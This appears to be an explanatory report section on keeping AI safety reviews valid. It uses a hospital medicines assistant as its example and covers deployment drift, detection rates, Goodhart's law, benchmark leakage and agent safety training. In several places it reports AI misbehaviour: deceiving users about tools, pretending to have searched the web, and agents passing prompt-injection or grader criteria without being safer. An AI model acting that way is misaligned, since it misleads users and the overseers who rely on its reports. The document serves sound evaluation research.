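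A review result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used automated graders to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model, although the largest shifts came with new models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those months, so changes in what people asked may not explain the drift. Either way, a reviewer who had recorded only the model's name would not have known that anything had changed.

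### Changes that reopen a review

The hospital should decide in advance which changes reopen the review, and how much of it.

| What changes | Example | What the pharmacists do again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier installs a new language model | All tests of the assistant's own replies, and the open-ended search for new mistakes |
| Instructions | Someone tells the assistant to keep its answers short | Tests of referrals and follow-up questions, which a short answer may leave out |
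| Tools | The assistant can now look up a patient's kidney results | The hazard list, since the assistant could misread a result or show it to the wrong person |
| Users | Parents start asking about their children's medicines | The claim itself, which covers only adult patients |
| Setting | No pharmacist is on duty at night any more | The check that referrals reach someone in time |
| Incidents | A patient receives a dangerous answer | Every finding that made this answer seem unlikely, and a search for similar ones |

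The certificate in the earlier example lapses as a whole if anyone changes the model, the form or the approved texts. That is safe, but if the supplier updated something every month, the whole review would have to be repeated every month. Reviewers would have less to repeat if each finding had its own validity conditions, meaning the facts that have to stay true for the finding to hold. In the redesigned assistant, the finding that all 2,400 approved texts are right depends on the form, the texts and the medical guidance behind them. If new guidance changes the dose of one drug, only 12 texts are affected, and a pharmacist can recheck them in 24 minutes. A new language model doesn't affect this finding, but the finding that the blocking program catches every dose has to be checked again, because the new model may write doses in a way the program does not recognise.

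It is harder to say how large a change must be to require a new review. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification in AI. The hospital could run the same 500 questions after every update and reopen the review if the share of patients referred to a pharmacist moves by more than six percentage points, which chance alone would seldom cause. It should compare each update with the release the pharmacists reviewed. If it compared each update only with the previous one, ten updates could each move the figure by two points in the same direction without reopening the review.

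Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Suppose the assistant gives one dangerous answer in every 10,000 conversations with kidney patients, and none to anyone else. At 10,000 such conversations a year, the hospital should expect one dangerous answer, which is within the limit of two. If more dialysis patients hear about the assistant and the number of conversations rises to 25,000, the hospital should expect two or three a year from the same software. The certificate therefore needs an end date as well as conditions, and someone should count the kidney patients every month. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, extra reviews after events such as a release or an incident, and automatic monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

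### What a year of service adds

Suppose the assistant has finished its first year, with 200,000 conversations and no known dangerous answer. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about three dangerous answers a year, which is more than the two the pharmacists will tolerate. This assumes the hospital would have noticed every one. If it notices only half, the upper bound doubles to about six. The table shows how the evidence weakens as detection gets worse.

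| Share of dangerous answers the hospital detects | Upper bound on dangerous answers a year | Chance of a clean record if there are really 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 in 485 million |
| 50% | 6 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 25% | 12 | 1 in 150 |
| 10% | 30 | 1 in 7 |

A clean year is still much better evidence than 520 clean tests, which could not rule out 1,150 dangerous answers a year. Even if the hospital detects only a quarter of dangerous answers, it can be fairly sure that the assistant is not ten times over the limit. But patients were exposed to the risk while the hospital collected this evidence, so service data can't replace the tests before launch.

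The hospital can measure its detection rate by slipping invented dangerous conversations into the records that staff search each month. If staff find 20 out of 40, the detection rate is around 50%. It could plausibly be as low as 34%, which would put the upper bound at about nine a year. Like planted faults, invented conversations may be easier to spot than real ones. A patient who took too much and felt ill may never have connected the illness with the website.

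Nobody knows what share of all AI incidents is detected. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates. Undercounting is likely because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and laws require reports only above a high threshold, but these reasons don't show how large the undercount is. The counts can also rise because more people use AI or look for incidents, so they are a poor measure of whether the average system is getting safer.

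Changes to the system make it difficult to build a long record. With perfect detection, the hospital needs 300,000 clean conversations to support its limit, which takes 18 months. With 50% detection, it needs three years. If the supplier replaces the language model every six months, the hospital can't collect enough conversations alone unless it has good reason to think that each new model is at least as safe as the last. Six hospitals of the same size could collect the three-year record in six months if they all used the same release with the same instructions and shared their data.

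### When suppliers know the questions

A result can also lose its value because people have learned what the review rewards. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It can happen without cheating. A conscientious supplier who hears that the pharmacists ask about methotrexate will fix those answers, and patients will be safer for it. But the pharmacists asked about methotrexate partly to find out whether the assistant handles weekly drugs correctly in general. After the fix, it may answer all 20 methotrexate questions correctly and still tell someone on weekly alendronic acid, a bone drug, to take it every morning.

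Systems can improve while a test becomes worse at detecting the unacceptable ones. Suppose 200 assistants take the pharmacists' test, and 100 are acceptable. The questions then leak, and every supplier trains on them. The training makes 20 of the unacceptable assistants acceptable, but most of the other 80 learn to pass without becoming acceptable.

| | Questions secret | Questions known |
|---|---|---|
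| Acceptable assistants | 100 | 120 |
| Acceptable assistants that pass | 95 | 114 |
| Unacceptable assistants that pass | 10 | 64 |
| Chance that an assistant that passes is acceptable | 90% | 64% |

Patients are better off on average after the leak, because more of the assistants are acceptable. But a buyer who relies on the test is worse off, because the likelihood ratio of a pass has fallen from 9.5 to about 1.2, which makes a pass no better as evidence than the supplier's word in the earlier example.

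### Agents trained on safety criteria

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) deliberately turned safety criteria into a training target for agents that use tools, such as a phone assistant that can delete apps. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote 2,353 practice tasks, 2,000 of them harmful, and a set of yes-or-no criteria for each. The criteria covered which tools the agent used, what information it passed to them, what it told the user and how helpful it was. The agent tried each task eight times, software scored the attempts, and the training made the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Ordinary programs could check every criterion except whether the agent had refused, which needed a language model.

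The researchers then tested the agents on four published safety benchmarks and on a separate test of whether they could still use tools correctly.

| Model | Average risk score before | Average risk score after | Correct tool use before | Correct tool use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 15.9% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 24.8% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | 28.2% | 68.4% | 71.0% |

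The improvement looks real, because the agents had not trained on the benchmark questions, but it was uneven. On one benchmark, in which an attacker inserts harmful instructions directly into the request, attacks on Qwen3-14B still succeeded 78% of the time after training, and GLM-4.7-Flash did not improve. The benchmarks were also not completely independent of the training. The practice tasks borrowed tool names, though not questions, from two of them, and several *RUBAS* researchers had helped build one of those two.

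If Loye and colleagues had reported only how well the trained agents met the *RUBAS* criteria, a high score would have shown that the agents had learned to satisfy the criteria, but not whether they were safer. For example, an agent could satisfy safety constraints by leaving out its reasoning altogether, so the researchers took points off for that.

A review can also miss an agent's faults if the agent was trained on the same criteria. People who revised GPT-5.1's criteria for 200 tasks generally made them stricter. An agent trained on the original, more lenient criteria may have learned to do things that a careful person would have marked down, and a reviewer using those criteria would still pass it.

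Even an independent safety benchmark can mislead if it is used alone. The lowest average risk score in the study, 6.9%, came from a version of GLM-4.7-Flash that a different training method had broken. It could no longer use tools properly, so it had few opportunities to do harm. In another experiment, the researchers left out the criteria on what information an agent passes to its tools. The safety score rose by 6.2 percentage points, but correct tool use fell by 3.8 points.

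Loye and colleagues say that their method is not a complete safety solution and that the agents may fail on new kinds of attack. A supplier could reasonably train the medicines assistant on the hospital's published criteria in the same way. The hospital should welcome this, and then test the assistant with material other than those criteria.

### A coding test that lost its meaning

The best-documented recent case of a score losing its meaning is SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding rather than safety. An AI system has to repair 500 real software faults, and a program tests each repair. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem, and developers routinely reported their scores on it. These scores can affect safety decisions because OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities.

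On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs, for instance because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. Second, models had seen some of the answers, since the problems came from public code that developers also use for training. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so after seeing only a task's identification number.

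The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that nobody could guess, a model that remembers the original repair is more likely to pass than one that is only good at programming. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the set, so a model without such memories could score little more than 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have measured memory. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the outside research organisation Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

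Safety tests can stop being informative too. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that combines several test sets into one score. On three of the four sets that seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. This doesn't prove that anyone trained on the items, since models may have become better at refusing. Whatever the reason, these three sets are nearly useless to a buyer comparing two current models.

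### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to test with questions the supplier has never seen. If each takes 15 minutes to write and check, 300 new ones take the pharmacists 75 hours. The assistant probably runs on the supplier's servers, so the supplier may be able to read the questions as soon as the pharmacists type them in. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions. They also suggest adding "canary" data, such as a unique string of characters, to the test set. If a later model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the test.

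Outsiders can't check secret items for mistakes, so the hospital could publish half of its questions and keep the other half secret. If an assistant fails 1% of 300 published questions and 4% of 300 equally difficult secret ones, the supplier has probably corrected the assistant's answers to the published questions without fixing the underlying problem.

Rotation means retiring some questions after each review and adding new ones. The new questions may be harder or easier, so the pharmacists should also test the previous release on them, which doubles the number of answers to mark.

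New items can also be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tests specifically for AI models, which will be slower and more expensive than collecting problems from public code.

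Outside testers are less likely to tailor their questions to the product, but they often lack the data to make those questions realistic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how far public data can fill this gap. They had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is close enough to tell a common problem from a rare one but too rough to check against the hospital's limit. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Outside testers of the medicines assistant would do much better with real helpline questions, but the hospital would have to pay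 someone to remove the names first.

### Whether scores predict incidents

The other remedies keep a score up to date, but none of them shows that the score ever predicted harm. To show that, someone would have to collect old scores and check whether the systems with better ones later had fewer incidents. No published study seems to have done this for AI safety scores. Many scores would also be hard to check because, as Yu and colleagues point out, benchmarks rarely specify what real-world quantity their scores are meant to approximate.

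The study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI comes closest. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to predict the rate after release. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. They also compared it with a more traditional test made of prompts that had caused trouble before, which covered only disallowed content, such as sexual or extremist material. For the kinds of disallowed content that changed this much, their method was right 92% of the time and the traditional test 54%, which is close to chance.

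Their method did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It also predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 for the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

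These results measure what graders counted as misbehaviour, not whether anyone came to harm. The same graders marked both the predictions and the real conversations, so a mistake they always miss would not show up as a prediction error. Still, the 54% is a good reason to ask any supplier who quotes a test score whether earlier scores on the same test predicted anything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found that their benchmarks were less useful in practice for judging systems in use than intended. Five people are too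 few to represent the field, but the finding carries some weight because benchmark developers have good reason to think well of benchmarks.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether a lack of clinical validation was associated with later recalls of AI devices in the United States. AI reviewers could use the same design to test whether safety scores are associated with later incidents. Recalls are an imperfect outcome because people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device, so a study of safety scores would also have to record how much people used each product.

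One hospital with about two dangerous answers a year has too few to run this study alone, but fifty such hospitals could expect about 100. Suppose half of the hospitals use assistants with above-average scores, and all the hospitals are about the same size and equally good at detecting mistakes. If 67 of the 100 dangerous answers come from the lower-scoring half, the score probably predicts harm. If the split is close to 50–50, the hospitals should stop using the score to choose between suppliers.
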